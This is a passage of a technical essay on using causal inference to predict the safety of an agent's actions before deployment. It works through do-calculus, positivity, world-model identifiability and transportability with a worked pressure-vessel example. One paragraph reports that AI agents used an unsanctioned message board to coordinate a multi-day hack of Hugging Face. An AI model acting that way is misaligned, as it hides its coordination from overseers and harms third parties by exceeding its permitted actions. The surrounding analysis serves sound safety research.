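An action can be new even if its name appears in thousands of records. Suppose the operators open the vent slowly by hand, but the agent's motor opens it in a fraction of a second. The sudden drop in pressure might crack the vessel. The logs and the world model represent both actions only as "vented", so neither a count of records nor a detector would show that the agent's action is new.

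Causal inference usually assumes that it doesn't matter how someone sets a variable. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, show what goes wrong when it does matter. In their invented example, total cholesterol consists of HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. The total is medium when one is high and the other is low.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Rate of heart disease |
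|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Suppose a doctor decides to set everyone's total cholesterol to medium. A drug that does this through high HDL and low LDL lowers the rate of heart disease from 48% to 10%, while a drug that does it through low HDL and high LDL raises the rate to 80%. In the records, 61% of people with medium cholesterol have heart disease, which is the wrong prediction for both drugs. The error isn't due to a lack of data, since 44% of people have medium cholesterol.

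A randomised trial of the first drug would find a rate of 10%, but it wouldn't show that another way of reaching the same cholesterol level gives 80%. Spirtes and Scheines consider a single figure misleading here, and suggest reporting the whole range of possible effects or answering "can't tell". The kind of verifier Dalrymple and colleagues propose could use the range, and would have to plan for the 80% rate.

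*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes experiments in which researchers put patients on diets meant to raise or lower total cholesterol. Some found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease and others found the opposite, because a diet can raise the total by raising either HDL or LDL.

A variable can be too coarse for predicting one outcome but not another. In a variation by Spirtes and Scheines, heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so setting the total to medium gives a heart disease rate of 30% with either drug. But a second disease depends only on HDL, so the effect on that disease still varies with the drug. Engineers who want to merge details into one variable therefore need to know which outcomes they will later have to predict. The usual condition for merging values is that they have the same effects. *Causal Abstraction Inference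 under Lossy Representations* (2025) uses the cholesterol case to motivate a weaker condition.

A better learning algorithm can't fix a bad choice of variables. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) considers a model whose only variables are total cholesterol and heart disease. The two are correlated, so a causal diagram that fits the data needs an arrow between them, but the paper argues that neither direction gives a valid model for certain interventions. An algorithm could therefore choose either direction and be wrong about those interventions. The same problem could arise with latent states, since each may stand for many physically different situations.

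### Why engineers cannot simply test every action first

Testing each action before the agent takes over would avoid much of this problem. This might be feasible for three valve positions, if the tests use the agent's motor and someone accepts the risk of damaging a vessel. But an agent that writes programs or sends messages has too many possible actions to test, so the testers would have to predict which ones it will choose.

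Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how well an observer can predict an agent's decisions in a new environment after watching it in the training environment. They make several assumptions that help the observer. The agent always picks the decision that is best according to its internal causal model, its beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the training environment are correct, and the observer knows both its goal and those effects. They call the agent *weakly predictable* in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

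The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. It will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the training patients had naturally. The AI could have either of two internal models, which agree on every result in the training environment. In the first model, when blood pressure is fixed, treatment 0 succeeds 20% of the time and treatment 1 succeeds 80% of the time. In the second, the rates are 80% for treatment 0 and 40% for treatment 1. The observer can't tell which model the AI uses, and so can't predict its choice.

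To rule out a treatment, the observer has to show that its best case is worse than the other treatment's worst case. The training data show how each treatment works for the 40% of patients who already had that blood pressure. For the other 60%, the AI might believe that a treatment would always work if their blood pressure were fixed at that level, or that it never would. Treatment 1 worked for all of the 40%, so its worst case is 40% and its best case is 100%. Treatment 0 worked for half of them, or 20% of all patients, so its worst case is 20% and its best case is 80%. Neither treatment's best case is below the other's worst case, so the observer can't rule out either one. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can't improve on this comparison without further assumptions.

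If the AI learns that some part of its environment has changed but not how, the observer provably cannot rule out any choice it might make, whatever the training data were. Watching the AI in several environments helps, and so does information about the new patients. But allowing for small errors in the AI's beliefs widens the range of choices it might make. In the example, if its probabilities can be off by up to 0.1, the AI might rate treatment 1 as much as 55 percentage points below treatment 0, up from 40.

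A recent incident suggests that the difficulty is practical as well as theoretical. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the investigators calls it "an absolutely wild incident" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

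The theorems of Bellot and colleagues limit only what an observer can infer from behaviour. Engineers who could read the agent's internal model would know more, and those who restrict the agent to a short list of tested actions have much less to predict. The plant's owners could do this by locking the dump valve and letting the agent choose only whether to vent. They would then lose any benefit from dumping, and such a restriction would be far harder to impose on an agent that writes software.

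## Deriving an effect from logs and a causal diagram

The plant's logs fit three models that predict different effects of venting. A causal diagram can sometimes settle such a disagreement by ruling models out. Its arrows carry no numbers and show only that one variable may affect another, so its assumptions lie in the arrows left out. Pearl (2012) points out in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* that if the diagram makes the effect identifiable from the logs, we can derive it without knowing the equations behind the arrows.

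The plant's diagram has arrows from fault to venting, from fault to rupture and from venting to rupture. While the fault is unrecorded, the diagram rules out none of the three models, because the two wrong ones only omit some of its arrows. The owners need to measure something else, and the diagram shows which measurements would be enough.

### Adjusting for a recorded cause

Suppose they install a sensor that always detects the fault, and collect another 10,000 records.

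| State of the plant | Vented | Ruptures after venting | Not vented | Ruptures after no venting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 1,800 | 360 (20%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| No fault | 800 | 16 (2%) | 7,200 | 144 (2%) |

The adjustment formula is

P(y | do(a)) = Σₓ P(y | a, x) P(x),

where x is the recorded situation, here the presence or absence of a fault. It takes the rupture rate for an action separately among faulty and sound vessels, then weights the two rates by how common such vessels are overall. With the rates in the table, this gives the correct 5.6% for venting and 13.6% for not venting.

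Engineers can check from the diagram whether a set of variables is suitable to adjust for. A back-door path from action to outcome starts with an arrow *into* the action, as in venting ← fault → rupture, and can make the two correlated even if the action has no effect. Under the back-door criterion, the chosen variables must block every such path and must not include anything the action affects. For example, if venting works by lowering the pressure, comparing vented and unvented vessels at the same pressure would make venting look useless.

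The sensor also has to be accurate. If it were right 90% of the time, adjusting for its reading would put the risk at 9.1% with venting and 5.1% without, so venting would still appear to raise the risk when it actually lowers it. Because the operators respond to the fault itself, adjusting for an unreliable reading only partly blocks the back-door path.

We can use the same records to evaluate an agent that uses the sensor. Venting only the faulty vessels gives 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6% again, so it is as safe as venting every time, but it needs only a fifth as many vents.

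### A formula that leaves the confounder hidden

Now suppose the owners have no fault sensor, but a gauge records the pressure shortly after the operators decide. The pressure is low in 90% of cases with venting and 10% without, whether or not there is a fault, and venting affects rupture only through the pressure. (To match the plant's original figures, faulty vessels must rupture 15% of the time at low pressure and 65% at high pressure, and sound ones 2% of the time at either.) The front-door formula then gives the effect of venting:

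P(y | do(a)) = Σₘ P(m | a) Σₐ′ P(y | a′, m) P(a′).

Here m is the pressure, and a′ runs over the actions in the logs. The logs would show these rupture rates:

| Action | Low pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Vented | 11.0% | 45.6% |
| Not vented | 2.4% | 3.7% |

The inner sum calculates the effect of pressure on rupture risk. Faults are equally common at low and high pressure among vented vessels, and also among unvented vessels, so comparing the two pressures within each group is fair. Operators vent 26% of the time, so the formula weights the vented row by 0.26 and the unvented row by 0.74. The resulting rupture risk is 4.6% at low pressure and 14.6% at high pressure.

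The outer sum combines these risks with the effect of venting on the pressure, without requiring anyone to detect a fault. Venting gives a risk of 0.9 × 4.6% + 0.1 × 14.6% = 5.6%, and not venting gives 0.1 × 4.6% + 0.9 × 14.6% = 13.6%.

The usual conditions are that every causal route from action to outcome passes through the intermediate variable, that no open back-door path links the action to that variable, and that holding the action fixed blocks every back-door path from that variable to the outcome. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (Wu and Robeva, 2026) shows that the formula can remain correct in some diagrams that violate the last two conditions, but that the first is always necessary. If the engineers replaced the pressure with a lamp that usually lights when the vent opens, the formula would return the overall rupture rate, 6.4%, for both actions. In a real plant,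 the second condition is the doubtful one, since a fault could easily raise the pressure by itself.

### The three rules of do-calculus

Adjustment and the front-door formula can both be derived with do-calculus, a more general method that Pearl introduced in 1995. It consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(·). If the rules turn the expression for an action's effect into one without do(·), ordinary logs are enough to calculate the effect.

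The rules depend on which paths in the diagram are blocked. Conditioning on a variable m blocks a path that passes through m as a link in a chain (→ m →) or as a common cause (← m →). If m is a common effect (→ m ←), the path is blocked unless we condition on m or on one of its effects. For example, an alarm might sound for either a fault or a heavy load. Faults and heavy loads may be unrelated overall, but when the alarm sounds, a light load is evidence of a fault.

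In the rules below, a stands for actions already imposed, w for other observations, and z for the variable we want to drop or reinterpret. Each letter may stand for several variables.

Rule 1 lets us ignore an observation:

P(y | do(a), z, w) = P(y | do(a), w),

if a and w block every path between z and y after we delete all arrows into a. Deleting those arrows represents the fact that a's usual causes no longer determine it.

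Rule 2 lets us treat an imposed action as an observed one:

P(y | do(a), do(z), w) = P(y | do(a), z, w),

if a and w block every path between z and y after we delete all arrows into a and all arrows out of z. Only back-door paths from z remain, so if these are blocked, the association between z and y reflects z's effect.

Rule 3 lets us ignore an action altogether:

P(y | do(a), do(z), w) = P(y | do(a), w),

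if a and w block every path between z and y after we delete all arrows into a and all arrows into z. (If z includes variables that affect w in the diagram without the arrows into a, we keep the arrows into those variables.) This rule explains why pushing down a barometer's needle doesn't change the chance of a storm. With the arrow from air pressure to the needle gone, nothing connects the needle to the storm.

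The adjustment formula for the plant takes only two of these rules. Probability theory gives

P(rupture | do(vent)) = Σ P(rupture | do(vent), fault) P(fault | do(vent)),

where the sum covers vessels with and without the fault. Rule 2 replaces the first do(vent) with plain "vent", since the fault blocks the only back-door path. Rule 3 removes the second do(vent), since venting does not cause faults. Huang and Valtorta (2012), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, note that rule 1 is never strictly necessary, because rule 2 followed by rule 3 has the same result.

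They also prove that the rules are complete, meaning that if the diagram and the distribution of the recorded variables determine an effect, some sequence of the rules and ordinary probability algebra will remove every do. If no sequence does, no other method can calculate the effect from the same diagram and distribution, because two models that fit both give different values for the effect. An algorithm can determine which case applies, and it returns a formula if one exists or reports failure if not.

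If a fault raised the pressure directly as well as prompting the operators to vent, the algorithm would fail on records of venting, pressure and rupture. Because it is complete, its failure would mean that no formula can derive the effect from those records and the diagram. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) extends completeness to effects among cases that share a given observation, which matters for an agent that chooses actions based on what it observes.

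If the derivation fails, the owners can still add inputs, because completeness concerns only what follows from the inputs given. The test figures in the vessel's manual were an extra input that made it possible to answer a question the logs and the diagram had left open. An assumption about the form of the mechanisms, such as linearity, can do the same.

If the causal diagram is missing an arrow, the algorithm may return the wrong formula, and only some such mistakes can be detected from the data. The calculation also normally assumes that acting on one case doesn't affect another. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, point out that vaccination can violate this assumption, since a person's risk of infection depends partly on whether others are vaccinated. Vessels that share a relief line might also violate it.

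### Plans with several actions

An agent acts repeatedly, and the results of one action influence the next. *Probabilistic Evaluation of Sequential Plans from Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (Pearl and Robins, 2013) describes the task as "evaluating a new plan by watching the performance of other planners". In its example, doctors give AIDS patients two doses of a drug that prevents a common infection. They base the first dose on medical history that nobody recorded for the analysis, and the second on the first dose and on whether the patient has since had the infection. The infection doesn't affect survival, because doctors can treat it, but it is a sign of a weak immune system, which does affect it.

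If we ignore the infection, the effect of the second dose is confounded. But we can't adjust for it in the ordinary way either, because the first dose affects it. The g-formula avoids this problem by taking the steps in order:

P(y | do(a₁), do(a₂)) = Σₓ P(y | a₁, x, a₂) P(x | a₁),

where a₁ and a₂ are the doses and x is whether the patient had the infection in between.

Some invented figures show the difference. Half of the patients get the first dose. Of these, 20% become infected, compared with 50% of the other patients. Among patients who had the first dose, doctors give the second to 90% of the infected and 10% of the uninfected. Among patients who get both doses, 40% of the infected and 10% of the uninfected die.

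The g-formula predicts that 16% of patients would die if everyone got both doses (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10%). The raw death rate among patients who got both is 31%, because most of them had the infection. Ordinary adjustment gives 20.5%, because it uses the infection rate among all patients, including those who never had the first dose.

For a plan of n actions, with an observation xₖ available before each action aₖ, the formula becomes

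P(y | do(a₁), …, do(aₙ)) = Σ P(y | x₁, …, xₙ, a₁, …, aₙ) Πₖ P(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁),

with the sum running over all sequences of observations. A world model does much the same calculation when it simulates a plan. It draws the next observation given the history and the planned action, adds it to the history, and repeats. A simulation built on logged frequencies therefore gives the plan's true effect whenever the g-formula does.

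Pearl and Robins prove that the formula is valid if, at each step, the recorded history blocks every back-door path from that step's action to the final outcome, with the later actions treated as already imposed. The observations used at a step must also not be effects of that step's action. Including too many observations early can make a later step fail, but Pearl and Robins prove that leaving out all superfluous observations at each step is always safe. Agents usually adapt their actions to what they observe instead of following a fixed list, and *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012) shows how to evaluate these adaptive plans with the existing algorithms.

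### What the formulas need from the logs

All these formulas end in conditional probabilities that have to be estimated from the logs. The adjustment formula for dumping includes P(rupture | dump, fault), but its estimate would be zero ruptures divided by zero cases, which is undefined.

The gap is easy to miss because the rules of do-calculus refer only to the diagram. We can restate an example from *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues, 2022) in terms of two valves. The operators always open both or close both, each valve may affect its own gauge, and a hidden factor affects both gauges. The two gauges agree with probability 5/9 when the valves are closed and 4/9 when they are open.

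In one model that fits these logs, only the second valve changes how often the gauges agree, and in another only the first does. If an agent opened the second valve alone, the gauges would agree with probability 4/9 in the first model and 5/9 in the second. (The paper gives these as the probabilities that both gauges read 0, but the correct values are half as large.) An algorithm based on do-calculus nevertheless classifies the effect as identifiable and returns a formula that conditions on a combination that never occurred.

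This is consistent with the completeness theorem, because Huang and Valtorta define identifiability only for logs in which every combination of recorded values has a positive probability. Real logs rarely meet that condition, but many formulas require only a weaker one. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) shows that adjustment only needs the action to have a positive probability in each situation. *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference* (Hwang, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies how to derive the condition that a given formula requires. According to *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026), finding conditions that are both necessary and sufficient remains an open problem.

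The front-door formula requires some records of low pressure without venting and some of high pressure despite venting. If venting always lowered the pressure and nothing else did, the logs would contain neither kind of record and the formula would be unusable. For plans, the condition applies to whole histories. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) requires that any event with zero probability in the logs also have zero probability under the plan. An agent's plan could violate this condition by combining familiar actions in an order that no operator ever used.

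*Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) distinguishes deterministic from stochastic positivity. Stochastic positivity fails if operators sometimes leave a certain kind of faulty vessel unvented but happen not to have done so in 10,000 records. More records could help in this case, since another 10,000 might include a few examples. They would not help with dumping, which operators never do, because deterministic positivity fails there.

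The owners can also ask the more modest question of what would happen under a policy that modifies the actions people already take. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) deals with such policies. Support isn't a problem if the policy only produces actions that the logs could have contained in the same situation. An agent that vented somewhat more often than the operators would meet this condition, but one that dumped the contents would not.

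### When the model has to find the state itself

A fault sensor gives engineers a named variable to adjust for. A world model that works from camera images has to construct its own latent state, which may mix the true variables together in a complicated way. Even if the model predicts the next latent state perfectly, it may not have recovered the true variables.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that a training method called LeJEPA can recover them. LeJEPA trains a network to give similar latent states to related images, such as nearby video frames. It also makes the latent states follow a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction), which stops the network from giving every image the same state.

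The theorem assumes that the true variables are independent standard Gaussians and that the latent state has as many dimensions as there are variables. It also assumes that each variable's value in the next frame is ρ times its current value plus Gaussian noise, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, the best possible network recovers the true variables up to a rotation or reflection, because any nonlinear distortion would make successive latent states less alike. If ρ is 0.9, the correlation between successive frames is 0.9 for a linear component, 0.81 for a quadratic one and 0.73 for a cubic one.

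They also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and statistics that don't change over time, only Gaussian ones guarantee this kind of recovery. Logs of purposeful behaviour are unlikely to meet this condition. In a test with a simulated two-jointed arm, a network trained on Gaussian samples of the joint angles reached an R² of 0.95, where 1 would mean that a linear map recovers the angles perfectly. On recordings of a trained policy moving the arm, the total R² never exceeded 0.5. Those recordings broke several assumptions at once, so the test doesn't show which one mattered most.

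Klindt and colleagues leave the effects of actions to later work. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, include them, under the assumption that the latent state z follows

zₜ₊₁ = A zₜ + B aₜ + noise,

where A and B are fixed matrices and the noise is Gaussian and independent of both state and action. They also assume that each image determines the state completely, that states and actions in the logs are jointly Gaussian, and that the statistics don't change over time.

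Two further conditions concern how the behaviour policy and the world interact. The least predictable direction of the state must be more predictable than any nonlinear distortion of it, and the actions must vary in every direction among cases with the same state. With unlimited data and perfect training, the model then recovers the state and the average effect of every action, again up to a rotation or reflection.

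The second condition may give little protection even when it holds. Suppose the behaviour policy follows the state closely but adds random variation with standard deviation σ. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model's error on more widely varied actions can be 1/σ² times its error on the logs, so with σ = 0.1 it can be 100 times as large. Training permits an error this large, but a particular model may do better. If σ is zero, the logs no longer determine the effects of other actions. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, models trained with σ = 0 predicted the logged actions accurately and the alternatives badly. Planning errors almost disappeared once the logged actions varied enough.

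These results help most with a robot whose cameras capture everything relevant and whose logged actions include plenty of random variation. They don't help with the plant's hidden fault, because the theorem assumes that the images reveal the whole state and that the noise is unrelated to the action. They also don't cover dumping, because a Gaussian policy that meets the second condition gives every action positive density. Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the average next state, and a verifier that has to bound the risk of a rupture needs to know how far outcomes can differ from that average.

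## Carrying results from the tested setting to the agent's setting

The formulas so far require logs from the plant where the agent will act, but the evidence often comes from somewhere else. Suppose the owners know the effects of venting at their first plant and want to put the agent in charge of a second one, where faults are more common. They need to know which of the first plant's results still hold there.

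Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers usually address whether a result applies in another setting by listing things that could go wrong. They write that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Their theory of transportability specifies which assumptions would justify applying a result in a new setting and how to adjust the result for that setting.

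### Marking what may differ

A selection diagram is a causal diagram with extra nodes, called selection nodes. An arrow from a selection node to a variable means that the variable's mechanism, or the distribution of the unmodelled influences on it, may differ between the two settings. Leaving the node out is a stronger claim, because it means the mechanism is the same in both. An engineer who puts a selection node on every variable hasn't assumed that any mechanism is shared, and so can't use anything from the first setting in the second. The standard definition also assumes that both settings have the same causal diagram.

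Let the second plant have a fault rate of 0.5 instead of 0.2, with every other mechanism unchanged. Its diagram needs one selection node, pointing at the fault. There is none at rupture, so a faulty vessel that somebody vents ruptures 20% of the time in either plant. We can therefore keep the first plant's rupture rates for faulty and sound vessels and weight them by the second plant's fault rate:

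P\*(y | do(a)) = Σₓ P(y | do(a), x) P\*(x),

where P\* refers to the second plant and x is the presence or absence of a fault. This gives

P\*(rupture | do(vent)) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11

P\*(rupture | do(not vent)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.31

Without the reweighting, the owners would expect a rupture risk of 5.6% with venting and 13.6% without it. Venting is still the better action, but under a safety specification that caps the risk at 10%, a verifier would wrongly approve it at the second plant. The second plant's raw logs would also be misleading. If its operators also vent 90% of faulty vessels and 10% of sound ones, ruptures follow 18.2% of vents and 7.8% of decisions not to vent.

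The formula needs only the fault rate from the second plant, so nobody has to experiment there. But reweighting by a variable that differs between settings isn't always correct. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If the cities differ only in age, reweighting the age-specific effects is correct. But suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age, and it also differs between the cities. If it differs only because New Yorkers are more proficient than Los Angeles residents of the same age, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, but not if it differs because New Yorkers are older. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the recorded data, because they didn't measure age.

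The same thing can happen with an alarm. Suppose the first plant imposed venting in a test and recorded only whether an alarm had sounded. The alarm sounds for 90% of faulty vessels and 10% of those without faults. At the second plant, it sounds half the time. Reweighting by the alarm predicts ruptures in 8.5% of cases with venting there, but the true figure is 11% if faults are more common at the second plant, or 5.6% if faults are as rare as before and the second alarm is just more prone to false alarms.

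A set of variables is *s-admissible* if, with the action imposed, knowing those variables makes the outcome independent of the selection nodes. Here the fault is s-admissible and the alarm isn't, at least when the fault rate differs between the two settings. Engineers normally check this on the diagram. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) takes a Bayesian approach to finding s-admissible sets without a diagram.

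### Which effects are transportable

The general definition allows for more data than the plant example used. We may have the first setting's logs, the results of any experiments there, and the second setting's logs. An effect is transportable if these three sources determine it uniquely in every model that matches the selection diagram.

Pearl and Bareinboim's criterion uses do-calculus. We write the effect in the second setting as P(y | do(a), s), where s marks that setting, and then try to rewrite it so that s appears only in terms without do(·). We can then estimate the terms without s from experiments in the first setting, since they are the same in both settings, and the terms with s from ordinary logs of the second.

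For venting, we split the effect by fault, as in the adjustment formula. The selection node affects rupture only through the fault, so s drops out of the rupture rates for faulty and sound vessels and remains only in the fault rate. This gives the reweighting formula. Pearl notes that the criterion is both necessary and sufficient for effects of the form P(y | do(a)).

In the simplest case, called *direct* transport, the effect is the same in both settings. This happens if the only selection node points at the action. For example, if the plants differ only in that the second plant's operators vent more often, the result of a randomised test of venting at the first plant also holds at the second, because randomisation removed the influence of the operators' habits.

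Transport is *trivial* if we can identify the effect from the second setting's logs alone.

Some effects combine the two. Take the version of the plant with a pressure gauge, in which venting affects rupture only through the pressure. A randomised test at the first plant shows a rupture risk of 4.6% at low pressure and 14.6% at high pressure. A sister plant has the same fault rate but a narrower vent, so a selection node points at the pressure. Its logs show that venting brings the pressure down 60% of the time, compared with 90% at the first plant. The risks at each pressure transport directly, and the sister plant's logs supply the new weights:

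0.6 × 4.6% + 0.4 × 14.6% = 8.6%.

As with the front-door formula, this assumes that nothing hidden affects both the operators' decision and the pressure.

### A vessel of a different metal

If the second plant's vessels are made of a different metal, the diagram needs a selection node at rupture, and the first plant's data no longer restrict the second plant's rupture rates. The second plant's vessels might never rupture, or they might rupture every time someone opens the vent.

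The owners can adjust for the fault at the second plant if its logs record it, which is trivial transport, but otherwise no formula gives the action's effect there from the available data. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) proves this impossibility for any diagram in which the action affects the outcome, a hidden factor affects both, and a selection node points at the outcome. The proof uses two models that match each other on the logs from both settings and on the experiments in the first. In the second setting, imposing a certain action produces the outcome half the time in one model and every time in the other.

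We can build a similar pair for the plant. Both metals below are consistent with everything anyone could learn at the first plant and with the second plant's logs.

| Second plant | Metal A | Metal B |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture if vented, with a fault | 20% | 15% |
| Rupture if vented, without a fault | 2% | 47% |
| Logs: rupture after venting | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Rupture if venting is imposed | 11% | 31% |

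In the logs, 90% of the vented vessels are faulty, so the result for sound vessels barely affects the average. If an agent always vented, half the vessels it vented would be sound. Without venting, vessels of either metal rupture in 31% of cases, and always venting would not lower that rate for metal B. More tests at the first plant can't show which metal the owners have, but a few tests of the second plant's vessels could.

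Bareinboim and Pearl also give an algorithm that handles any selection diagram. It splits the effect into factors, one for each cluster of variables linked by hidden common causes, and tries to obtain each factor directly from the first setting's experiments or from the second setting's logs. If it can't obtain a factor from either source, it reports failure and returns the part of the diagram responsible, called an s-hedge. They prove that an effect is transportable exactly when the diagram contains no s-hedge, so the algorithm finds a formula whenever one exists. The selection node responsible for a failure need not be near the outcome.

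The theory assumes that every variable may change the effect of every other. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that assuming some variables don't interact can make further effects transportable. The guarantee depends on the selection nodes being right, and data can reveal only some of the missing nodes.

### Putting an agent in charge as a change of setting

Pearl and Bareinboim show that an effect is transportable if we can identify it from the second setting's logs. When every variable has a selection node, the effect is transportable only if we can identify it from those logs. Identification is therefore the special case of transport in which the two settings share no mechanism.

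Bareinboim and Pearl also describe the move from logs to interventions as a move between two populations that differ only in whether people choose the action or somebody imposes it.

We can use the same idea to draw an agent's deployment as a change of setting, even at a single plant. Control passes from the operators in the first setting to the agent in the second. If the agent changes only the rule for venting, the diagram has one selection node, at the action, and results from a randomised test carry over unchanged. The owners would have to adjust raw figures from the operators' logs for the fault before carrying them over.

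To draw the diagram, engineers also have to ask what else the agent changes. If its motor opens the vent much faster than a human hand, the diagram should have another selection node at the pressure or at rupture. In the two-city example, New York has logs before the trial's results arrive, but a setting with the agent in charge has none until the agent starts work. The owners can measure today's fault rate in advance, but they would have to test the effect of the faster motor separately.

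### Carrying over a policy

Agents usually follow policies that respond to what they observe. *General Transportability of Soft Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) extends transportability theory to such policies, including partly random ones. Its motivating example is a rover that NASA trains in the California desert and sends to Mars.

The effect of a policy is a weighted combination of the effects of fixed actions, and the policy itself supplies the weights. At the second plant, for a policy π that takes action a with probability π(a | x) in situation x, the rupture rate is

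Σₓ P\*(x) Σₐ π(a | x) P(rupture | do(a), x).

An agent that vents 90% of the faulty vessels and none of the sound ones would have a rupture rate of 0.5 × (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60%) + 0.5 × 2% = 13%. The operators there have the same rate, because they miss as many faults and their extra vents on sound vessels don't affect the rupture rate.

Even when the effects of fixed actions transport to a new setting, the effect of a policy that chooses between them can fail to. Suppose the only data come from a test at the first plant in which the operators tossed a coin to decide whether to vent, and nobody recorded whether the vessel had a fault. The rupture rates of 5.6% with venting and 13.6% without carry over directly to an identical third plant. But the agent there has a fault sensor and will vent only faulty vessels. In fact, venting helps only when there is a fault, so this policy gives a rupture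 rate of 5.6%. If faults made no difference to ruptures, the test could have had the same results, but the policy would give 0.2 × 5.6% + 0.8 × 13.6% = 12%. The test data can't distinguish these two cases because they don't show how the effect of venting depends on the fault.

Correa and Bareinboim prove the general result that a policy's effect is transportable exactly when we can transport the effect of the fixed actions on the joint distribution of the outcome and the other variables that influence it under the policy. They also give a complete algorithm that can draw on several settings at once.

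In one of their examples, a hospital wants to evaluate a new protocol for two treatments given in sequence. Doctors choose the second treatment, a₂, after seeing whether the patient develops a secondary condition, z. One other hospital matches the target in how the condition develops after the first treatment, a₁, but its patients' survival may differ. Another matches in survival but not in how the condition develops. Neither hospital's data are enough alone, but together they give

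P\*(survival; π) = Σ P₂(survival | a₁, a₂) P₁(z | a₁) π(a₂ | z, a₁) π(a₁),

where P₁ and P₂ come from the two hospitals and π is the new protocol. The sum runs over both treatments and the condition. The formula is valid for the paper's diagram and for the protocols those hospitals were following, so it isn't a general recipe for pooling data.

### Bounds when no formula exists

A safety case may not need an exact figure. If the owners don't know the second plant's fault rate but the other mechanisms are unchanged, the rupture rate lies between 2% and 20% with venting, and between 2% and 60% without. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls an effect *partially transportable* if the available data and the selection diagram place it in an interval narrower than 0 to 1. A verifier that accepts a rupture rate of at most 10% can't approve venting on this evidence. If an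 inspection showed that at most 40% of the vessels were faulty, the upper limit for venting would drop to 9.2%, and the verifier could approve it.

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a general way to compute the worst case. The method replaces the unknown influences on each variable with a choice among all the possible responses. A vessel, for example, might rupture whatever the operators do, never rupture, rupture only if vented or rupture only if not vented. The proportions of these types are unknown, but where the selection diagram has no selection node, they must be the same in both settings. The method searches the proportions that fit the data for those that give the worst result. For larger problems it uses neural networks and a gradient-based search. This calls for some caution in a safety case, because a search that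 stops before reaching the true worst case will return a bound that is too optimistic.

They mainly study predictors, and one of their examples shows that low error in known settings can be a very poor guide to error in a new one. A classifier that uses the ten causes of a label plus one further signal is wrong 1% of the time in one training setting and 4% in the other. In the new setting, where the signal is pure noise, it is wrong 49% of the time. A classifier that uses only the causes is wrong 20% of the time in all three settings. A third classifier uses a single *effect* of the label, which the label happens to produce in the same way in all three settings, and is wrong at most 5% of the time. Using only causes therefore doesn't always give the predictor that works best across settings. But an agent choosing actions gets little use from a stable effect of the label unless it also knows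 the effects of its actions.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) uses bounds of this kind to narrow down which actions an agent has to try. The agent never needs to try an action whose best case is worse than another action's worst case. The intervals for the plant overlap, so this comparison alone wouldn't exclude leaving the vessel unvented. But both rupture rates depend on the same unknown fault rate, and venting is at least as safe at every possible value of that rate. Park and Lee's guarantee on how much the agent loses while learning holds only if the bounds are valid. The paper also corrects graphical statements, algorithms and proofs from their earlier work, so engineers should take the formulas from the latest version.

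### When people respond to the new policy

The agent's policy can also create differences between the tested setting and the agent's own. Suppose the maintenance crew learns that the agent will vent every vessel and starts inspecting the vessels less often. If the fault rate then rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the first plant in our example now matches the second, and the rupture rate under constant venting is 11% instead of 5.6%. The reweighting formula still works, but it requires the fault rate after the crew has adapted, which nobody can measure in advance.

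Pearl and Bareinboim mention a similar case in medicine. A trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, so manufacturers rush to sell products that lower it. The finding then changes the population, so a drug's effect needs reassessing.

The best-known argument of this kind comes from economics. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued in 1976 that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can predict the results of a new policy. Economists at the time described the economy with equations of the form

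yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x includes the policy variables, θ is a set of parameters and ε is random disturbance. They estimated θ from past data and then simulated other policies with the same θ. But θ partly reflects how people behave, and people behave according to what they expect. A new policy changes their expectations, and therefore θ. Lucas stresses that he isn't complaining about bad estimates. The problem would remain if economists knew the old θ exactly.

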